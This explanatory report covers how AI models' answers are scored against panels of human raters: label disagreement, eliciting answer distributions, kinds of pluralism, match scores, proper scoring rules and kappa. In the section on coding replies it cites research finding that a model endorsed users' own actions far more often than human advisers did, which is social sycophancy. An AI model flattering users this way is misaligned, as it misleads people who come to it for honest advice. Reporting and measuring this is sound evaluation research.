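# Scoring AI models against panels of human raters, and how far a panel represents a population

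## Background: model answers, rater panels and populations

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many questions on which people disagree, like whether a comment is offensive, which of two replies is more helpful, or whether a city should close streets to cars. To compare a model's answers with people's, researchers recruit a group of people, ask them and the model the same questions, and compute a score. Some then conclude that the model does or does not reflect the public's views. That conclusion depends on the score, but also on how the researchers questioned the model, whom they recruited, and whether those people resemble the public.

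### Why a single correct label fails

The older, simpler practice in machine learning is to have several people label each example, treat the most common label as the "ground truth" or "gold label", and discard the others. A model's accuracy is then the share of gold labels that it reproduces. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grants that this makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Someone who answers Milan has made a mistake, and the majority vote removes it. Majority voting makes much less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic.

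Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, describe a news site that wants a language model to flag comments that break its rules. The model matches the majority vote of the site's trained raters on 80% of comments, which sounds like a reason not to deploy it. That figure counts all missed comments equally, although failing to flag one that 90% of raters would flag seems worse than missing one that 60% would flag. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, similarly object that two comments can get the same label although the votes behind them were quite different. They add that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item and assume that this is enough to find the correct answer.

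Only some rating tasks have a correct answer. A tumour is present or absent whatever radiologists think, but whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it. Resnick and colleagues point out that content moderation can be treated as either kind of task. A platform may hold that its written policy determines the correct answer in every case, so that disagreement among raters only shows that a case is hard to judge. Or it may hold that a post which 90% of raters find dehumanizing is more dehumanizing than one which 60% do.

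Some disagreement between raters is carelessness, such as misclicking or skimming the instructions. Plank proposed the term *human label variation* for the plausible differences that remain once such errors are removed, and there is now fairly good evidence that many do remain. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had already argued that the spread of a crowd's readings of a sentence is useful information about the range of reasonable interpretations. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked raters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied the context they gave. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed with each other and other pairs consistently disagreed, which random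 errors would not produce.

Raters also disagree about the data that developers use to train chatbots. HelpSteer2 is a public collection of about 12,000 pairs of replies, each judged by three to five people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 24% of the examples, even after excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on how the field's view of disagreement has changed, cites an estimate that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and another such dataset.

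A majority vote also discards some people's answers far more often than others'. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how closely each annotator in existing datasets agreed with the majority label, after correcting for chance agreement. When annotators judged whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82, about a third, had very low agreement with the majority. In a separate dataset on positive and negative sentiment, Black annotators agreed with the majority label somewhat less than white annotators did (0.37 against 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That gap is small, and the differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant, so the evidence for differences between individuals is stronger than the evidence for differences between groups.

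Models can score much worse once the labels of non-majority groups count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its score fell to 0.73 when those labels were properly included. The paper concludes that no classifier can satisfy every user on such a task, so somebody has to choose whose labels it should follow.

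For these reasons, evaluators began to keep every rater's answer. The individual answers can be used to compute the majority but can't be recovered from it. Prabhakaran and colleagues and Plank both urged dataset makers to publish the answers unmerged, and HelpSteer2, which at first released only average scores, later did so. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found disagreement still treated as technical noise. Their review was thematic and included no counts, so it can't show how common this is. But Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that even researchers who set out to model disagreement mostly go on to test their models against majority labels.

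### Terms, and an example

An *item* is one question or case that a researcher gives to both the model and people. A *rater* is a person who answers or judges items. The *panel* is the set of raters whose answers a researcher uses for a given item or study. The *rater pool* is the larger group the panel comes from, such as the members of a crowdwork site, where people do small online tasks for pay. The *target population* is the group someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all adults in a country.

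An *answer distribution* is the share of answers that fall on each option. Resnick and colleagues picture an item as an urn of coloured balls, for example eight orange and two blue, and each rater's answer as a draw from the urn. Populations and panels both have answer distributions. A model has one too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question yes on one run and no on the next.

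One example of a yes/no question, from Wu and Bodhwani (2026) in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, is whether the city should expand its car-free streets. The numbers here are invented. Among the city's adults, the target population, 60% would answer yes and 40% no. The model answers yes 90% of the time and no 10%. A panel of nine raters, all of whom we assume understood the question and answered sincerely, splits 6 to 3 in favour of yes. In a real study nobody knows the 60/40 figure, which is why a panel is needed. A panel of nine also cannot split exactly 60/40, and the closest it can get is 5 to 4 or 6 to 3.

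### From nine raters to a city

To conclude from such a study that the model reflects the city, or that it doesn't, we have to generalize from a batch of sampled answers to the model's answer distribution, from the panel to the rater pool, and from the rater pool to the target population. Any one of these three inferences can be wrong even if the other two are right.

If the model says yes in nine runs out of ten, its long-run rate could easily be 75% or 97%. More runs will narrow that range, but the researcher still has to decide what to record. The options are the probabilities the model gives to the option letters, the answers it actually produces, or the percentage of people it says would answer yes. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these are different quantities and should not be substituted for one another. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the percentages that models stated came closer to the shape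 of human opinion than the letter probabilities did, but the letter probabilities determine what a model answers, and the two can even favour different options. So the model in the example could correctly report that about 60% of the city would say yes, and still answer yes nine times in ten itself. A researcher who recorded only the stated percentage would mistake the model's estimate of the city's opinion for the way the model itself answers.

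A panel's majority can differ from its pool's by chance. If 60% of the pool would answer yes and 40% no, a randomly drawn panel of nine will still have a majority for no about 27% of the time. Large datasets are less safe from this than they look, because a few people can produce many labels. In one dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, 18 annotators made all 86,529 judgments of hate speech. Fleisig and colleagues observe that crowdwork projects often set no limit on how much one person may label, so the result may mostly reflect the opinions of the few people who label the most.

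The error in going from pool to population comes from who joins the pool, not from chance. American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, are younger and more often white than the country as a whole, and Resnick and colleagues state that if the pool differs systematically from the population of interest, the estimate is biased. Suppose the members of a crowdwork site, being young, would split 75/25 for car-free streets. A panel of nine thousand of them would split very close to 75/25, which is a precise estimate of the members' views but not of the population's. A panel of nine would barely help distinguish this pool from one that splits 60/40, because a 6 to 3 result turns up about 23 times in 100 with the 75/25 pool and about 25 times in 100 with the 60/40 pool.

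Xu and colleagues recommend building a rater pool like a survey sample, starting by defining the target population. It is therefore natural to test a panel against the conditions that opinion polls must meet. Outsiders often cannot do this because, according to an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022.

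The choice of population can also change the verdict on a model. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A, and the model's figures for the two groups are reversed. The model matches the combined population exactly, with 50% preferring A, but is off by 60 percentage points on each group.

### Three kinds of pluralism

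"Reflecting the public" can also mean different things. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralism that a model might have.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) If asked about car-free streets, it would give the case for and against, and the 60/40 split would hardly affect its response. But somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance.

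A *steerably pluralistic* model can answer from a given perspective when a user asks it to, such as that of someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first. The test is whether the answer is faithful to that perspective, because a model may readily change its answer and still produce a stereotype.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. On the street question, it would say yes in 60 runs out of 100. Comparing the answers of a model and a panel mainly tests this kind of pluralism, and the result is weak evidence about the other two kinds. For example, a model that always sets out both sides may serve a reader well without producing a distribution of yes/no answers to score.

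Whether a model should copy a population's split is a separate, normative question, and people disagree about it. Sorensen and colleagues hold that AI systems should reflect human diversity, and they present evidence that standard training methods may reduce distributional pluralism. They acknowledge that a model that matches a population repeats its common opinions most often, including harmful ones, and that it is unclear whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot should match.

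Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at a workshop on pluralistic alignment, reject the aim of making a model faithful to the public. They want minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no public preference can lower. Much of their case concerns matters of fact. For example, typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, and a model faithful to the public would make the same mistake. This is a good argument about vaccination rates, but it is weaker for a question like car-free streets, where there is no such fact to get wrong. Kazeev and Phan also leave a wide range of legitimate value trade-offs open to pluralism. For these, they allow for models that present several views or adapt to one, but they don't list matching the population's proportions as an option.

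A related dispute is about whether the people an AI system affects or those with expertise should decide how it behaves. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines an argument for a public vote based on the jury theorem, which says that, under certain assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. Supporters would have to show that the assumptions hold here and that an electorate of experts alone would not have the same advantage. Fleisig and colleagues would decide task by task, relying on people with medical training for medical labels and treating a community's norms as a matter for all its members.

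A panel score can't be used to decide between these positions. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A city council that used the model to forecast a referendum on car-free streets would want it to answer yes 60% of the time, but a resident who asked the same model for advice would have little use for an answer chosen at random with those odds.

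## Getting a model's distribution of answers

In the car-free streets example, the model answers yes 90% of the time. A researcher can get a figure like this by asking the model the question many times and counting the answers, by reading the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, or by asking the model to state percentages. These methods often give very different numbers for the same model and question.

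### How each method works

In *repeated sampling*, the researcher asks the model the same question m times, each time in a new conversation, and records the answers. The share of yes answers estimates how often a user would get a yes with the same wording and settings. The conversations are kept separate because earlier questions can affect later answers, as they do with people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did so after a question about Al Gore.

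The share of m draws in which a model gives a particular answer has sampling error. If the model's long-run rate for that answer is p, the standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/m), and about 95% of such shares fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For p = 0.9 and m = 25, the standard error is 0.06, so the margin is about 12 percentage points either way.

| Draws | Margin for a 90% share | Margin for a 60% share |
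|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±19 points | ±30 points |
| 25 | ±12 points | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±3 points | ±5 points |

Adding 12 points to 90% gives more than 100%, so a method that never goes above 100%, such as the Wilson interval, is better for high shares. For a 90% share in 25 draws, the Wilson interval runs from about 73% to 97%. Even a model that answers yes in all 20 of 20 runs might still answer no up to 14% of the time.

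*Reading token probabilities* avoids this error. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher labels yes as A and no as B, ends the prompt just before the model would write the letter, and looks up the two probabilities. Suppose A has 0.72, B has 0.08, and tokens that would begin other replies share the remaining 0.20. Dividing the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.80, gives 90% yes and 10% no.

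Reading a model's token probabilities gives an exact distribution, but only for the first token after one prompt. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models' first-token probabilities often failed to match the answers the models then wrote. The method is also impractical for long lists of options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of travel destinations, estimates that covering 300 airports would take 300 to 900 runs of the model for each distribution. Most companies that sell access to models also reveal only the most probable tokens.

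*Asking for a stated distribution* takes the fewest requests. The researcher asks the model what percentage of the city's adults would say yes, and one reply gives the whole distribution. In the destinations study, repeated requests for a single destination produced almost no variety, while one stated distribution covered 34 or 35 places. But the percentages are the model's estimate of how other people would answer, not a count of its own answers.

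### Stated percentages against actual answers

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measured this gap on five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The models had to reproduce how particular groups, such as Democrats or women, answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys and 100 from international surveys. They also had to reproduce the groups' ratings of how likely they were to read each of 235 books. The prompt either just named the group or also showed how it had answered up to five other questions. The score was the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

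GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.229 and its letter probabilities 0.550, where lower is better. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than the letter probabilities did. Meister and colleagues also had the models write out 30 simulated answers in one reply, and GPT-4's answers scored 0.278. Some of that distance is sampling noise, since 30 draws from the true distribution would have scored 0.115.

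Crowd workers tried the same task on the American questions and the books. Their guesses about other people's opinions scored 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. Meister and colleagues found GPT-4's better score unimpressive, because people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

The simplest experiment used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The models could state this probability accurately, but the probabilities they assigned to the tokens H and T were far off. Missing information can't explain the error, because the prompt supplied the correct probability.

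The gap persists in newer models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents, and asked for either one answer or a probability for each option. They compared the pooled results with the human answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 also means identical. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.274 with single answers and 0.037 with stated probabilities. The smaller Llama model gave unusable replies to 85% of the requests for probabilities on that survey, so the method also needs a reasonably capable model.

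*Speak vs. Know* had three models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a given country. On average, the models' stated percentages and letter probabilities gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions. Stated percentages were also spread too evenly across the options, while letter probabilities were too concentrated. On a scale from 0 (one option gets everything) to 1 (all options get equal shares), human answers averaged 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and letter probabilities 0.32. The model averages cover six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

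Stated percentages that are too even can still score well if a population's answers happen to be spread evenly. The model OLMo 3.1 was trained on virtually no Mongolian text, yet of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia's answers were the second closest to the model's stated percentages. Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so any flat distribution would have matched them.

*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the two distributions. This average has the same top answer as the letter probabilities in 96% of cases, compared with 72% for the stated percentages alone, but the distance from human answers rises from 0.288 to 0.338. It may be a good compromise for simulating a survey, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives each answer. Repeated sampling is the safest way to measure that, and letter probabilities are a reasonable shortcut if they agree with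 sampled answers on a subset of the items.

### Choices that change the numbers

*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks a token. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A model that says yes 90% of the time at T = 1 would do so 99% of the time at T = 0.5, 75% at T = 2, and always at T = 0. Temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely, but it does change the model's distance from the panel, so a researcher could tune it until the model resembled the panel. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, rescaling of this kind cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273, though it barely helped Llama 3 70B. A distance measured this way describes a retuned model rather than the one people use. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, avoided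 this problem by leaving ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at their default settings and asking each survey question 20 times.

The order of the answer options can affect a model's answers more than the wording of the instruction. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on different mixtures of opinion texts shifted a model's values. Rephrasing the instruction changed the results less than changing the option labels or their order, and reversing the order usually reversed the direction of the measured shift. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, though the underlying model was very small.

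Larger models are often less affected by the order of the options, but not always. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, except in gpt-5-mini, where they reached 23 percentage points. That model leaned towards the last option in yes/no questions and towards the first when it restated its view in open text, so no single correction would work for both formats.

The usual remedy is to reverse the order of the options in half of the draws. The researcher should still report the two halves separately, because a model that always chose the first option would score 50/50 overall and look evenly divided even though it had no view on the streets.

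The answer format also affects the distribution. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used both an agree/disagree scale and open text, because models, like people, may tend to agree with whatever statement they get, and because open text is closer to how people use chatbots. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model choosing from multiples of 10 between 0 and 100 bunched its answers on a few values, while an open question on the same range gave a smoother spread. When a model is compared with a panel, both should answer in the same format. Studies of a chatbot's ordinary replies need free text, which then has to be sorted into categories. Wightman and colleagues did this with fixed rules, which were right for 97.6% of the 127 replies they checked by hand.

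Some replies fit no category. Suppose 25 runs of the street question produce 18 yeses, 2 noes and 5 replies of "it depends". Dropping the five gives 90% yes. Keeping them as a third answer gives 72% yes, 8% no and 20% "it depends", and counting each of them as half a yes gives 82%. The researcher has to apply the same rule to the panel, and raters can answer "it depends" only if the form lets them.

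Refusal rates also vary between models, ranging from 0.8% for a Mistral model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the study by Wightman and colleagues. To compare all ten models on the same questions, they left out eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes some of the questions on which disagreement is most interesting.

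A rule for coding replies can exclude most of them. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models endorse what users say they have done, counting only replies that explicitly endorsed or criticized it. By this measure, Qwen3-8B endorsed users who asked for general advice 83% of the time, compared with about 50% for human advisers. But only 115 of its 1,000 replies took an explicit stance. About 4% were neutral, and the rest endorsed the user only implicitly, so they were not counted.

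### Why chat models lose spread

Developers train a model to predict text, then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current post-training methods make a model's answers match human distributions less well. Models without post-training match them better but follow instructions poorly. Sorensen proposes Spectrum Tuning, which trains models on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary. It improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism.

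The loss matters most where the public is divided. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that models prompted in the ordinary way put too much probability on one answer in such cases. These cases are common. In 57% of the question–country pairs in one collection of international surveys, no answer had more than 60% support. The street question, with its 60/40 split, would also count as divided by that measure.

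Researchers disagree about whether reasoning, the text many models write before answering, narrows the range of their answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that it did in simulated surveys, apparently by committing the model to one justification. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found that suppressing the reasoning left the diversity of answers unchanged. It attributes the loss of diversity to the training data and concludes that changing how the model is used can't fully restore it. *Beyond Averages* is more relevant to opinion questions, because the other study covered a broad set of tasks, including some with checkable answers.

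Current commercial models differ widely in how much their answers still vary. Wightman and colleagues got the same answer every time on 15% of questions from DeepSeek V4, 54% from GPT-5.5 and 77% from Claude Opus 4.6. A chat model may vary its answers to some questions and still not have a usable distribution. Kang found that a small open model put nearly all the probability on one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and recommends checking for spread before interpreting letter probabilities as survey responses.

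### Telling a stable split from random answering

An overall rate can hide how a model behaves on each item. A model that endorses half of all users might always endorse the same half, or it might endorse each user at random with 50% probability. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed to rule out random endorsement because their training method had lowered Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate to about 50%.

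One study drew ten replies to each of 250 prompts and had another model label each reply as an endorsement or not. If a share p of the replies to a prompt are endorsements, two independent replies to that prompt get the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². The within-prompt agreement is the average of this probability over all prompts. The between-prompt agreement is the probability that replies to two different prompts get the same label. The difference between the two agreements equals twice the variance of p across prompts, so it measures how much the model's answer depends on the prompt.

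On general advice questions, the trained model had a within-prompt agreement of 0.886 and a between-prompt agreement of 0.513. Labels assigned by coin flip gave 0.677 and 0.501. Two flips of a fair coin should match half the time, but estimating the label probabilities from m replies raises the expected within-prompt agreement to 0.5 + 0.5/m, which is 0.55 for ten replies and about 0.667 for three. The coin's 0.677 is close to the figure for three, which fits the finding that only 28% of the trained model's replies to these questions took an explicit stance. The model should therefore be compared with a simulated coin that has the same number of usable replies, rather than with 0.5.

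Both the difference and the within-prompt agreement are necessary. When users said they meant to do harm, the difference was only 4.3 points, less than the coin's 6.8. The model still wasn't answering at random, since it criticized nearly everyone and its within-prompt agreement was 0.967.

For the street question, a model that says yes 90% of the time has a within-prompt agreement of 0.82. A model that matched the city's 60/40 split would have 0.52, almost the same as a coin flip. So a model that is supposed to reproduce a divided public can't be required to have high agreement. Its share of yes answers should be stable instead, staying near 60% in a second batch of draws and when the options are reversed. With 100 draws, the 10-point margin of error barely separates 60% from 50%, but 400 draws separate them clearly. The researcher also has to check other questions, because a model that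 said yes 60% of the time to every question would pass this test on the street question.

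## Match scores: agreement with one rater at a time

The *match score* is the probability that an answer drawn from the model equals the answer of a randomly chosen rater. Suppose option k makes up a share m_k of the model's answers and a share r_k of the raters' answers. The model and the rater both pick option k with probability m_k × r_k, and the match score adds up these probabilities:

M = Σ m_k r_k

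On the car-free streets question, the model and a random adult from the city both answer yes with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and both answer no with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The match score against the population is therefore 0.58. The match score against the panel of nine, six of whom answered yes, is 0.9 × 6/9 + 0.1 × 3/9 ≈ 0.63.

### Why even a small panel gives an unbiased estimate

The panel's 0.63 is 0.05 too high. Another panel of nine might have split 5 to 4, which gives 0.54, or 7 to 2, which gives 0.72. But the average over all the panels that a random draw could produce is exactly 0.58.

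This happens because the match score is linear in the raters' shares. For this model it equals 0.1 + 0.8r, where r is the panel's share of yes answers. In a random sample of any size, the expected value of r is the population's share, 0.6, so the expected match score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. This holds even for a panel of one rater, which produces a score of 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.58. The same argument applies with more than two options, because the score is still a sum of the shares r_k, each multiplied by a fixed number.

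Resnick and colleagues build their method on this property. They define a classifier's value as its expected score against one randomly chosen rater, and prove that one rater per item is enough for an unbiased estimate. If several raters are available, they recommend scoring the model against each one separately and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance. (A majority vote is not linear in the raters' shares, and scoring against it can bias the estimate.)

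The argument assumes that the researcher drew the raters at random from the target population. If the raters instead came from the crowdwork site whose members split 75/25, the expected match score would be 0.70, however many took part. Resnick and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which algorithms that did well against labels from Mechanical Turk workers did worse against labels from other groups.

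The model's answers must also be independent of the raters' answers. This fails if the model learns something about each rater before it answers. Suppose all the residents who own a car are against car-free streets, all the others are in favour, and a researcher tells the model who owns a car. The model could then match every resident while still answering yes 60% of the time. The real agreement rate would be 100%, but the formula, which uses only the overall shares, would give 52%.

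### Why the most common answer scores best

A match score of 0.58 is close to the best a model can get on this question without knowing who it is being compared with. If a model answers yes with probability p, its match score against the city is 0.4 + 0.2p. A model that always answers no gets 0.40, and one that always answers yes gets the maximum, 0.60. A model that copies the city's 60/40 split gets only 0.52. So a high match score is not evidence of distributional pluralism, and on a divided question it may be evidence against it.

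For any population, the maximum match score is the share of the most common answer, and a model reaches it by always giving that answer. Small panels overstate this maximum, so reporting a score as a fraction of it can mislead. In random panels of nine from this city, the most common answer has an average share of about 0.66, compared with 0.60 in the whole city.

*Scoring Rules*, a chapter by Zhang and Ding for a forecasting course, describes the same flaw in weather forecasting. If forecasters who give snow a probability of p earn p points when it snows, a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% does best by announcing 100%.

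A model can match more individual answers than random guessing does and still be worse at reproducing the spread of human answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to predict how individual Americans answered opinion surveys, mainly by rewarding exact matches. The model matched 51.6% of answers from people it had not seen in training, compared with 46.4% for answers drawn at random from each question's overall human distribution. But the model's answers were much further from the human distribution, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.104, compared with 0.007 for the random draws.

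The trained model's input also included each respondent's demographic profile, so some of its extra matches may come from using that information and not just from favoring common answers. On 65 other questions, Qwen3-4B without any extra training matched 51.5% of answers and the random draws matched 51.3%, yet the model's divergence was about twenty times larger than that of the draws.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, so one decision has to serve everyone. If people split 60/40, the more common answer satisfies 60% of them, while choosing at random in the same proportions satisfies 52% on average. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly consider arbitrary judgments very undesirable in a model that advises people on how to behave.

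The match score also gives more weight to the news site's missed comments when more raters would flag them. A miss lowers the score by 0.8 points on a comment that 90% of raters would flag, and by 0.2 points on one that 60% would flag.

The match score is a bad choice when the aim is to reproduce the spread of opinion, as in simulating a survey or forecasting a referendum. A developer who used it to choose between models would pick the one that always answers yes, and training a model on it would push the model toward doing the same.

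### Proper scoring rules

The repair is to subtract a penalty for concentrating on a few answers. The *quadratic score* is twice the match score minus the sum of the squared model shares:

Q = 2M − Σ m_k²

The sum of squares is the model's within-prompt agreement, which for the 90/10 model is 0.82, so the quadratic score is 1.16 − 0.82 = 0.34. Against the 60/40 city, the scores of four possible models are:

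| Model's share of yes | Match score | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.34 | −0.98 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −∞ |

The copying model now comes first and the model that always answers yes comes last. To see why, we can rewrite the expected quadratic score, as *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) does, in the form

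Q = Σ r_k² − Σ (m_k − r_k)²

The first sum is the probability that two randomly chosen people agree, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) points out. It is 0.52 for this city and does not depend on the model. The second sum is zero only if each of the model's shares equals the population's, so any departure from the population's split, in either direction, lowers the score.

A scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery call the match score the *linear score* and show that it is not proper, despite its intuitive appeal. A rule that gives a point whenever the rater's answer is the model's most probable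 one is proper but not strictly proper. Under that rule, the 60/40 model, the 90/10 model and the model that always answers yes all score 0.60 against the city, so reporting the true split neither raises nor lowers a model's score relative to the other two.

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's answer, averaged over raters. It penalizes small probabilities much more heavily than the quadratic score does, and if the model gave zero probability to even one rater's answer, the average is minus infinity. *Probable but Not Valid* prevents this by mixing each model distribution with 1% of a uniform one. The quadratic score is safer when a model's probabilities are estimated only by repeated sampling, because an answer that never appears in the sample may still have a nonzero probability.

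The quadratic score is still linear in the raters' shares, so a random panel of any size gives an unbiased estimate of it. Here the panel of nine happens to give 0.45 instead of 0.34.

Squaring the model's shares makes its answers look more concentrated than they are when the shares come from only a few draws. With ten draws from the 90/10 model, the sum of squared shares averages about 0.84 instead of 0.82. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) corrects this by counting how many pairs of different draws agree. Nine yeses and one no make 45 pairs, of which 36 agree, giving an estimate of 0.80. Individual estimates vary, but their average is correct.

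Two draws from the model are enough to estimate its expected quadratic score. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* adds a point for each draw that matches the observed answer and subtracts a point if the draws match each other. The estimate is the average of this result over many comparisons.

Papers define the quadratic score differently. Gneiting and Raftery subtract a further 1, so that a perfect forecast gets zero. Others reverse the sign and treat the score as an error. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both orientations are in use, so comparing published results requires knowing whether high or low scores are better.

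### Correcting for chance agreement

A model can agree with raters often even if its output doesn't depend on the items. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a grader that marks every answer correct. If 70% of the answers are correct, this grader is right 70% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa*, the most common correction, compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that would arise if the model and the raters kept their overall rates but answered without regard to the item:

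κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

For the grader, P_o and P_e are both 0.7, so kappa is 0. Correcting for chance can change how strong agreement looks. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators gave the same label to 41–44% of 90 items, for a kappa of only 0.17.

Kappa is meaningless for a single opinion question. On the street question, the agreement expected from the overall rates is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, which equals the match score, so every model gets a kappa of 0 (or an undefined one). Kappa needs several items to measure whether the model's answers vary with the raters' from item to item.

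Kappa still gives higher scores to models that choose the most common answer. Suppose 60% of a city answers yes to one question and 40% answers yes to another. A model that always gives the majority answer matches a rater 60% of the time on both questions. Since yes and no are equally common overall, P_e is 0.5 and the model's kappa is 0.20. A model that copies both splits exactly gets 0.04.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. *SpecEval* (2025), which asked people whether model replies complied with a written policy, got low kappas because nearly all the replies complied. For instance, if two raters each call 95% of replies compliant and agree on 92% of them, kappa is only 0.16. A low kappa in such a case may just mean that nearly all the items had the same clear answer.

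A related measure, *Scott's pi*, calculates P_e as if the model and the raters had the same overall rates. If both answer yes 60% of the time and they agree on 70% of items, kappa and pi are both 0.375. If the model instead answers yes 50% of the time and the raters 70%, with the same agreement, kappa rises to 0.40 and pi stays at 0.375. *Answer Matching* prefers pi for this reason, and pi is the better choice when it matters whether the model's overall rates are right.

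Forecasters often rescale a score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, and kappa has the same form. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such rescaled scores are generally improper even if the original score was proper, although for at least one of them the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts. It is simpler to report the quadratic score next to the score of a plain reference, such as a model that gives every option an equal share.

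### Partial credit on ordered scales

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the match score treats a 4 and a 5 as being as different as a 1 and a 5. One remedy is to count answers within one point as a match. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) did this when comparing a model's ratings with those of three annotators, one at a time, on 80 cases. The model's rating was within one point of the annotator's on 87%, 96% and 79% of the cases. The annotator with the lowest figure also agreed least with the other two, a pattern that a single average would have concealed.

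Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings differ, and less credit the further apart they are. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used linear weights on a scale from 0 to 2, because confusing 1 with 2 is a smaller error than confusing 0 with 2. The hiring study used quadratic weights, which are based on the squared distance between ratings and so give more credit for small differences.

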